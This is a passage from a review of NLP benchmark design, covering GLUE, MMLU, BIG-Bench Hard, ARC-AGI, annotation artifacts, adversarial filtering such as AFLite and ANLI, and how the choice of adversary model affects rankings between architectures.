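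Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a different criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that GLUE and ImageNet are haphazard collections, like the museum in the children's book that inspired the paper's title, which claims to hold everything but shows the Muppet Grover an odd assortment of rooms. To measure general language understanding, designers would choose tasks from a theory of what understanding requires, but the designers of these suites mostly collected what colleagues found interesting and what was easy to obtain.

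Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE's tasks do not systematically test pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The suites also mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, although a person can largely master a language's grammar but never finish learning facts. Raji and colleagues also say that GLUE neglects negation. That is fair for the scored tasks, but the diagnostic examples cover several kinds of negation.

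The broad label matters because people repeat it. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone towards general AI. Raji and colleagues would prefer to use benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks. For broad questions they favour other methods, such as systematic sets of test sentences, analysis of a system's errors, and experiments that remove one component at a time. They also think benchmarks steer research towards particular methods, and cite chess, which in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through possible moves and neglect other problems.

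Their critique makes a good case that these suites measure less than their names suggest. It is weaker evidence for the Construction claim, because they mostly blame designers for choosing convenient data. If designers take whatever data is at hand, the suites may suit the dominant architecture only because researchers had collected that data to train and test similar models. The critique does not show whether this happened.

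In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) examined how well benchmark designers explain their choices. They adapted a method from educational testing into a worksheet of 20 questions and filled it in for three benchmarks, including SuperGLUE. The questions cover what ability a benchmark measures, why its items reveal that ability, and what evidence supports each choice. Liu and colleagues found that the designers justified few of the many decisions they described. For example, SuperGLUE's designers call one task a test of causal reasoning but do not define causal reasoning or explain how it contributes to general language understanding. Designers often defended a scoring method by saying that earlier work had used it, and they rarely checked whether a score measured what they intended.

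Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed reasons the designers gave elsewhere. When a paper gives no reason for a choice, readers can't tell whether the designers had current models in mind, copied an earlier benchmark or didn't think about it. The reasons a paper does give may be incomplete, since designers write them after making their decisions and want reviewers to approve.

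Even a complete and honest account of the designers' intentions would not show what effects their choices had. GLUE's designers intended it to be neutral between architectures, but Dehghani and colleagues suspect that its sentence pairs helped transformers. SuperGLUE's designers expected the gap between machines and people to be hard to close, but models had essentially closed it about a year later. To find out whether the preference for simple formats changed which architecture scored highest, someone would have to test several well-tuned architectures on the benchmark with and without excluded tasks like QuAC.

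### Multiple choice for models that write

The link between model and test became more explicit with MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted that developers train transformers on Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but that existing benchmarks tested little of the specialised knowledge in those texts. They designed MMLU to close this gap.

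The designers therefore did not include a large training set. A model sees at most five worked examples from a subject before answering, so it must have learned most of the subject beforehand. The designers also had reasons unrelated to transformers. They said the procedure was closer to how people take exams, and it gave models less opportunity to pick up annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in training examples that give away the answer.

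Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for practical reasons. They acknowledged that some researchers wanted to evaluate the text that models write, but said that such text was notoriously difficult to score and had no standard measure. Students had collected many of the questions from practice material for human exams, where multiple choice was already common. To test GPT-3, the researchers ended the prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. GPT-3 was built to write text, but this method did not require it to write a sentence. For the rolls problem, it would have to choose a letter without first writing down that 4 trays of 12 make 48.

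GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science and mathematics and involved calculation. It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations but did not reliably apply that order. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it picked up facts more easily than procedures. It also had no space to write out its working, which may have lowered its scores in these subjects, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

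MMLU's few-example procedure suited GPT-3, but UnifiedQA, a transformer that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored higher. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, five points more than GPT-3 with 175 billion.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to BIG-Bench, including logic puzzles, physics problems and tests of social bias. Researchers then selected 23 of these tasks to form BIG-Bench Hard. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) list the selection rules in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. A task needed at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, a score from human raters, and answers that could be marked by exact match or multiple choice. A final rule removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the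 average human rater.

The surviving tasks were hard for models that had to answer immediately. Schaeffer and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester puts a few worked examples with written reasoning before the question, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, this method beat direct answers on average across the 23 tasks. Most of the gain came from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating a logical expression. On tasks closer to ordinary language, the improvement was small, and some scores fell.

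They also tried worked examples with deliberately bad reasoning. One example stated that English does not permit multiple negatives and used this to simplify a logical expression, but still reached the right answer. These examples helped almost as much as the correct ones. The experiment used only one model and does not show exactly why the prompts worked, but it makes it less likely that the models had lacked the logic and learned it from the examples. Some of the difficulty that had qualified these tasks for BIG-Bench Hard came from how the tests were run, and a new prompt removed it without any change to the model.

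By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, attribute several of its weaknesses to the fact that its tasks only had to be too hard for the models of 2022. Most tasks needed few steps of reasoning, and the average question was only about 700 characters long. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, a model could identify a triangle just by counting three line commands.

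Kazemi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built the replacement around two of the company's models, a general-purpose Gemini model and a Gemini model trained for reasoning. They wrote a harder version of each task, ran both models on it, and kept revising or replacing the task until both scored below 70%. They based one revision on how a model was solving the task. The original task asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The designers made the expressions much longer, but this had no effect, and they saw from the model's working that it was writing the expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced the plain truth values with statements in words and mathematics that the model had to evaluate first.

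On the finished benchmark, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, using a kind of average that a few very low task scores pull down sharply. The gap suggests that the benchmark could still distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it does not show how well the tasks would have separated models with weaknesses unlike Gemini's. Gemini's failures were not the designers' only guide, since they also tried to keep the original range of skills and add new ones, such as learning an unfamiliar rule from the question.

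ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to build a test against the dominant approach. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in 2019 because he thought benchmarks rewarded skill acquired through huge amounts of training, and that intelligence is better seen as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without special knowledge, but early language models did very badly.

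Chollet started from a theory of intelligence, as Raji and colleagues ask, but existing models still influenced his test, ARC-AGI, because he wanted to expose something they lacked. A system descended from the approach he criticised still did well on the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5% on the original version using a very large amount of computation, and the organisers released a harder version the following year. ARC-AGI is also a counterexample to the broad form of the Construction claim, because it became famous while the leading models could barely do it.

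### How widely researchers reuse benchmarks and how quickly they wear out

A designer's choices matter more when many researchers use the same test. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers working on the same task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, used datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning papers and the datasets they used.

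They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For *n* datasets with usage counts x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the coefficient is G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄). They multiplied it by n/(n − 1) to correct for small groups. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. For example, a group of 40 papers would have that value if 24 used one dataset, 10 a second, 4 a third and 2 a fourth.

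The coefficient rose by an estimated 0.11 over the five years, after allowing for the size and age of each group. Datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. In at least half of the computer vision groups, researchers took 72% or more of the datasets they used from other tasks. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers used a dataset made for that task.

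Language research was less concentrated than this suggests. The rise in concentration was smaller there and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. In half of the language groups, borrowed datasets made up less than 27% of use. Koch and colleagues also note that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need a common test to compare results. Their counts show how far a few designers' decisions could spread, but not whether those designers had a particular architecture in mind.

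In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation. To measure saturation, they divide the difference between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, by its estimated statistical error to get R, then calculate an index, S = exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and they count 0.7 or more as high.

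Akhtar and colleagues estimated error as if a test with *n* questions had only √n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. With an effective size of 100, the index is about 0.8, which counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions it is practically zero, because a two-point difference is then very unlikely to be chance. When the team repeated their analysis with the full sizes, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the effective size, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

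Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open answers. This counts against the idea that closed formats saturate faster because they suit language models, but it is only weak evidence about architecture. Designers had probably made both kinds hard enough for the models of their time, which would hide a difference in how well the formats suited those models, and the study includes no rival architecture for comparison. Keeping the test questions private also made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Among benchmarks of similar age, those with larger test sets and those written by experts were less saturated.

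Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard among the benchmarks that had not saturated, although Kazemi and colleagues had already reported scores above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Both can be true because the index measures how close together the leading models' scores are, and five models can all score very high and still be far enough apart to rank. For the same reason, a benchmark can look saturated when every leading model is stuck at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues note that a new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

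Designers usually respond to saturation with harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether old questions still contain useful information. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected the full records of how newer models solved them. They had another language model act as a judge and compare pairs of these records. They then used its judgements to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions that the judge never saw.

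For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3, compared with assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. Simple features such as answer length did not do significantly better than that assumption. Most of the useful information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, and hiding the reasoning made the error roughly three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because companies often withhold the reasoning of their closed models.

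A benchmark can look exhausted because its scoring rule records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Changing that rule would let designers keep questions they hadn't chosen for being hard for the newest models. But the new scoring method also depends on existing models, because it learns from earlier ones what a capable solution looks like. When the researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way, so a safety team relying on it then would have underestimated them too.

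## Experiments on adversarial test sets

Researchers have run experiments to measure the effect of one important design choice, the use of an existing model to select hard items. Most of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

### Models that answered half the question

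The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that was neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that received only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, compared with a baseline of 35%.

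The workers had left annotation artifacts. To contradict a caption quickly, many used a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Hypotheses that followed from the premise often contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones tended to add a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example turned dogs in a field into animals outdoors. Models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis seem to have relied on the same patterns. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest.

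Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten, and on one it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for any model, 80.6%. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's own test hypotheses and 88% of those that GPT-4 had written.

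McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that uses both the premise and the hypothesis. A model might predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This is correct when the premise is "The driver paid the baker and left" and the hypothesis is "The driver paid the baker", but wrong when the premise is "The driver paid the baker" and the hypothesis is "The baker paid the driver". MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 pairs that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS by generating 30,000 pairs from templates. The shortcut gives the right label for half of them.

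BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut of inferring entailment from word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% when the hypothesis reused the premise's words in any order, 4% when the hypothesis reused a run of adjacent words, and 16% when it reused a complete clause or phrase. Random guessing would score 50%. Linguists who judged a sample of HANS scored 97%, and crowd workers scored 76%.

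McCoy and colleagues also tested three models that were not transformers, and the models' ranking depended on the test. On MultiNLI, a model that builds up each sentence according to its grammar scored 67%, below a model that ignores word order (72%) and a recurrent network (77%). On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the grammar-based model scored between 2% and 11%, while the other two never exceeded 3%. It even narrowly beat BERT on the adjacent-word pairs, by 6% to 4%.

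These scores give some support to the Ranking claim, but all of them are far below chance. The higher-scoring models relied on the shortcut slightly less, but none had learned the rule. Training data mattered more than architecture. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT and the recurrent network scored about 100% on HANS. Only the model that ignores word order still failed badly, scoring 26% on reordered words, because its design prevents it from telling apart two sentences that contain the same words.

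### Deleting the easy items

One response to artifacts is to delete the items that give themselves away. Gururangan and colleagues warned that this could backfire. If a designer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a way to find predictable items without anyone having to list the artifacts first. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large set of pronoun puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on other datasets. It works as follows:

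1. The designer trains the adversary model on a small part of the dataset and discards that part. For WinoGrande, this took 6,000 of 53,000 items, and the adversary was RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT.
2. The adversary converts each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its features.
3. The designer splits the items at random, trains a very simple classifier on the numbers from one part, and has it predict the answers in the other part. This step runs many times with new splits.
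4. Each item *i* gets a predictability score, p(i) = (correct predictions of *i*) / (all predictions of *i*), which counts only the splits where the classifier had not trained on *i*.
5. The designer deletes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a chosen threshold. The process then returns to step 3, and it ends when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

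For example, if the simple classifiers predict an item correctly in 45 of 50 attempts, its score is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.75 would remove it.

Filtering SNLI with RoBERTa as the adversary lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering also cut the training set to 92,000 pairs, but a random cut to the same size lowered accuracy only to 88.3%, so most of the drop came from which pairs remained. There is good evidence that the filter removes real shortcuts. RoBERTa trained on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs scored 46.3% on the HANS pairs where the adjacent-word shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 28.2% after training on all 550,000. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are easy but contain no shortcut.

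### What filtering does to a comparison

As an earlier example showed, filtering can make two equally good models look very different. A table of their errors shows what the filter deletes. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 items correctly and their errors are independent:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 64 | 16 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 4 |

A designer who uses A as the adversary keeps the 20 items in the bottom row, where A scores 0% and B scores 80%. The designer also deletes the 16 items that A passes and B fails, so nobody who uses the filtered test can see B's distinctive weakness.

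If A and B each make 20 errors and share 16 of them, B passes 4 of the 20 items left after filtering and scores 20%. In general, B's score on the filtered test is 1 − s/e, where *e* is the number of A's errors and *s* is the number that B shares. A high score therefore shows that B differs from A, but doesn't show that B is better.

Le Bras and colleagues' results are closer to the case of shared errors. They filtered SNLI with three adversaries and tested a recurrent network, BERT and RoBERTa on each version. RoBERTa scored highest on every version, even the one filtered with its own features, where it scored 62.6%, compared with 57.0% for BERT and 51.9% for the recurrent network. It also lost fewer points than the other two. On ImageNet, the adversary was EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network. Its score fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, but it remained the best of eight models.

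These results count against the idea that an adversary is always penalized most, but the test was weak. AFLite deletes items that simple classifiers can predict from the adversary's features, which leaves some items that the adversary can answer. Le Bras and colleagues also retrained every model on filtered training data, so the adversary could learn from harder examples. They compared only three language models, which differed so clearly in strength that a moderate penalty would not have changed their order.

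### Writing items against a model

Model-in-the-loop collection is more direct, because people see the model's answers as they write. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used it to build the ANLI dataset. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to match. The worker then saw the probability the model assigned to each label, and kept trying until the model chose the wrong one, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. At least two other people checked each item the model got wrong.

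In one example, the passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger adversary on the new data. The adversary was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the second and third, with one model picked at random to answer each time. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and the average time per confirmed error rose from about 200 seconds to 355. Reasoning about numbers featured in 38% of the first-round items that Nie and colleagues examined, and in a smaller share in each later round.

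The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so the BERT model that served as the first adversary scores 0% on the first round. RoBERTa, trained on the same older datasets, scored 47.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. In the second round, RoBERTa was the adversary and scored 19.3%, while a weaker BERT model with similar training scored 32.6%, which is about chance.

Nie and colleagues also trained models on all three rounds together with the older datasets, which allows a fairer comparison. One of these models was XLNet, another transformer from 2019, which annotators had never tried to fool when writing the test examples.

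| Accuracy, % | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6.2 points in the first round, whose items were written against BERT, but trails it in the second and third, whose items were written against RoBERTa. With 1,000 to 1,200 items per round, XLNet's 1.8-point lead in the second round could be chance, but the swing of 8 to 10 points between the first round and the later two probably isn't. A researcher would choose RoBERTa using only the first round and XLNet using only the third. Nie and colleagues conclude that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because their developers trained them on different texts.

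*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform for dynamic benchmarks, starting with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Between 33% and 44% of the examples people wrote produced confirmed model errors, including 35% for sentiment, a task that some researchers considered solved. This favours dynamic benchmarks on the Attention claim, because they drew attention to an ability that ordinary test scores had made look solved.

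Dynabench has to show workers whether the model was wrong, so it started with tasks where the answer is a label or a phrase from a passage. Kiela and colleagues left open how to extend it to models that generate text. Collection was also expensive, at about $1.00 per ANLI example compared with $0.50 per checked SNLI example.

### Eighteen adversaries

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the most thorough test of how the choice of adversary affects rankings. They used 18 pretrained transformers, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both as adversaries and as the models under test. They filtered four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues, they filtered only the evaluation items and not the training data,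 so their results show the effect of filtering a test. They repeated the training and the filtering three times each and averaged the results.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On the full MultiNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%.

On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the models' rankings, even excluding each model's result on the test it had filtered. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

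Some of this instability is probably noise. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are on average about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remain, the standard error of one score near 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points, so chance alone would reorder many of the models. Phang and colleagues offer the same explanation, and add that a perfect filter would reduce every model's score to the level of random guessing.

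When Phang and colleagues tested a model on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it almost always ranked several places lower than on the full test. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Noise does not explain this pattern, because random error would have moved some models up, and none rose. The difference from Le Bras and colleagues' finding may be largely due to the choice of models. The top seven in the 2021 experiment scored within two points of each other on the full MultiNLI test, so a modest penalty was enough to lower a model's rank by several places.

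Filtering also selected items whose answers people dispute. Five people had labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and an answer needed at least three votes to become official. The stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed on the items that survived. They agreed very often on the items AFLite removed in its first pass. Some of the disputed items may be difficult, and others may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

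Any filter that keeps the items a model fails will also collect items whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have this fault and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. The filter keeps the 98 sound items that the model fails and usually the 20 faulty ones too, since a correct answer to those is marked as an error. The share of faulty items rises from 2% to about 17%. A model could then score higher by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key.

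Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. AdversarialQA has three separate sets of questions, which people wrote to fool BERT, RoBERTa, and an older recurrent model called BiDAF, respectively. Both datasets were hard for all models. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about items that people write, because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in these datasets.

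Nearly all the models in the main experiment were encoders like BERT, and all were transformers, the dominant architecture. The experiment therefore supports the Ranking claim across different pretrained transformers. It did not test whether using a transformer as the adversary would change how a different architecture ranks.

### Training on adversarial data

Researchers also hoped that adversarial items would make better training material. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool a similar transformer called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All the groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay, and the first two also received 15 cents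 for each question that fooled the model. In total, 984 people wrote more than 150,000 questions over seven months.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary questions. Training on adversarial questions mostly helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 points on the three AdversarialQA sets. On new ordinary questions, it scored 67.9%, while the model trained on ordinary questions scored 74.4%. The model trained on adversarial questions also typically did worse on 12 outside datasets, which ranged from biomedical questions to school textbooks.

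Workers were randomly assigned to write adversarial or ordinary questions, so the difference must come from the presence of the model and the bonus rather than from differences between the workers. The adversarial questions required numerical reasoning more often, probably because workers had found a weakness in the model and kept returning to it. This suggests that an adversarial benchmark measures a somewhat different mix of skills from the ordinary task, so a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

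One round may be too few to judge the method. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment that limited the inference task to a small number of passages so that workers could complete 20 or more rounds. The experiment compared examples written with no model, against a fixed model, and against a model that changed between rounds. According to Phang and colleagues, models trained on adversarial data from many successive rounds performed better. Using so few passages favours the method, though, because workers can eventually cover most of the difficult cases.

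Shirali and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, however, proved that dynamic benchmarks that alternate between fitting a model and collecting its failures can stall. A hypothetical example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model can handle only two of three kinds of question at a time. Workers find that it fails on the third kind, the model learns that kind and forgets the first, and in the next round workers find that it fails on the first. Every round produces new errors and an apparent repair, but the model's overall ability never changes.

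Kiela and colleagues anticipated this risk and recommended testing on all previous rounds as well as the latest one, which would expose the forgetting. The proof shows only that progress can stall, so it is compatible with the better results from many rounds. But it means that falling error rates from one round to the next are not enough to show that a model is improving.

### Screening questions against today's models

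The best-known recent benchmark of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions. Its organisers tested each question on leading models before contributors could submit it. They tested questions with images on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. Contributors could submit a question that needed an exact answer only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

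This panel was a stronger adversary than a single model, but it was less diverse than one might expect from six models, because one company made four of them and all six were generative language models. The panel's low scores on the finished exam were partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions, as was BERT's zero on ANLI.

A question can also pass the screen by chance. Suppose each of four models has an even chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, independently of the others. The question passes if at most one model succeeds, which has a probability of 5/16, or about 31%. Each model would still get about half of the passing questions right on a second attempt. For exact-answer questions, which pass only if all four models fail, the probability is 1/16. The paper notes that the models used to screen the questions could still score slightly above zero later,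 because their answers vary from run to run.

Designers in 2026 were using less severe rules. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that take in both images and text, the designers generated 2,200 candidate questions and tried them on four models from four companies. They sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly. Of these, 610 were answered correctly by exactly two models and only 147 by none. Because two models could answer each of the questions that made up most of the pool, the penalty for any one model was much smaller. The designers treated questions that every model failed as possibly ambiguous or invalid, a sensible precaution given Phang and colleagues' findings on disputed answers.

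*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 15 filters that rely on a panel of models. One of them keeps an item only if the panel's average pass rate is between 20% and 80%. Such a rule spreads influence over which items are kept across the panel and produces a test that separates its members well. But it deletes items that no current model can do, so the test can't show when a new model has gained an ability the panel lacked.

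Screening can also target shortcuts instead of difficulty, as AFLite was originally meant to do. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges and showed models the four options without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chose correctly 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the law, so a model that has learned legal language can rule out the second without seeing the question.

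Ovcharov showed Haiku each item eight times, with the options in random order, and deleted the item if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. Haiku's accuracy on the remaining 8,128 items fell to 20.4%, below chance. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the questions.

The filter did remove items with usable clues, since eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on them, but it could not find clues that Haiku was too weak to use. These remaining clues helped some models much more than others. Ovcharov corrected for models that favour one answer position, such as a small Llama model that answered A to 92% of items. After this correction, four of 18 models still scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5.6 gained 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.0, while most of the others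 gained almost nothing.

Part of this advantage may reflect legal knowledge, which the exam is supposed to test, but it does not show that a model can apply the law to a question. The response format mattered more than the subject. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options were references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question, and models that saw only the options scored at chance.

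### Harder for every model, and several adversaries

Defenders of adversarial selection can point out that the selected items are usually hard for other models too. In an unusually clear example from Kaushik and colleagues, RoBERTa and BERT were trained on the same 23,100 ordinary questions. On the questions that fooled BERT, BERT's exact-answer rate was 0% by construction, and RoBERTa's was only 7.3%. RoBERTa's rate was 32.7% on questions that workers wrote with no model present. In the terms of the worked example, the two models shared about 93% of BERT's errors. Some of those questions may have had faulty answers, which would cause any model to fail, but the overlap is still large.

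Phang and colleagues found the same general pattern on AdversarialQA, where stronger models still did relatively better. A designer who only wants to know whether there is room for improvement can therefore learn a good deal from an adversarial test. The test is less reliable for choosing between models of similar strength, because a small difference in shared errors can decide the winner.

Researchers usually propose using several different adversaries. Kiela and colleagues recommended groups of models with different architectures, and Dynabench's fourth round of inference items used two. Kiela and colleagues also raised the problem of models that do not exist yet. They suggested, without guaranteeing it, that a varied group is a reasonable approximation if its members are already fairly good at the task.

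Adding a third model, C, to the worked example shows what this remedy can do. C also answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and the three models' errors are independent. The designer takes half the test from A's failures and half from C's. A and C each score 0% on their own half and 80% on the other, for an average of 40%. The comparison between A and C is now fair, but B, which was not an adversary, still scores 80% and appears twice as good as either. If the designer keeps only the items that both A and C fail, 4 in 100 remain, A and C score zero, and B still scores 80%.

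Using several adversaries therefore removes the bias among them but can leave a bias in favour of models that were not used as adversaries. This matters for the thesis that benchmarks suit the dominant architecture, because when all the adversaries are transformers, adversarial selection lowers transformers' scores and may make a rival architecture with different mistakes look better than it is. It would also hide the rival's weaknesses, since the designer has discarded items that transformers get right and the rival gets wrong. None of these experiments compared transformers with a well-developed rival on items selected by a panel of transformers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

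Phang and colleagues add that using more adversaries would cost more and would not solve the problem of disputed answers, which appeared with every adversary they tried. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that helped build it. Designers could also publish the items they filtered out, as Ovcharov did. In the worked example, the full set of 100 items would show that A and B are equally good, and the 16 deleted items would show where B fails.

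## Comparisons of architectures under changed tests

The adversarial experiments mostly compared transformers with one another. Testing the Ranking claim across architectures requires giving the same architectures a different test and checking whether their order changes. On a benchmark for long inputs, changing the training procedure cut one design's lead over the transformer from about 12 points to half a point. In image classification, the order of the leading designs barely changed even when researchers replaced every picture.

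### Long Range Arena

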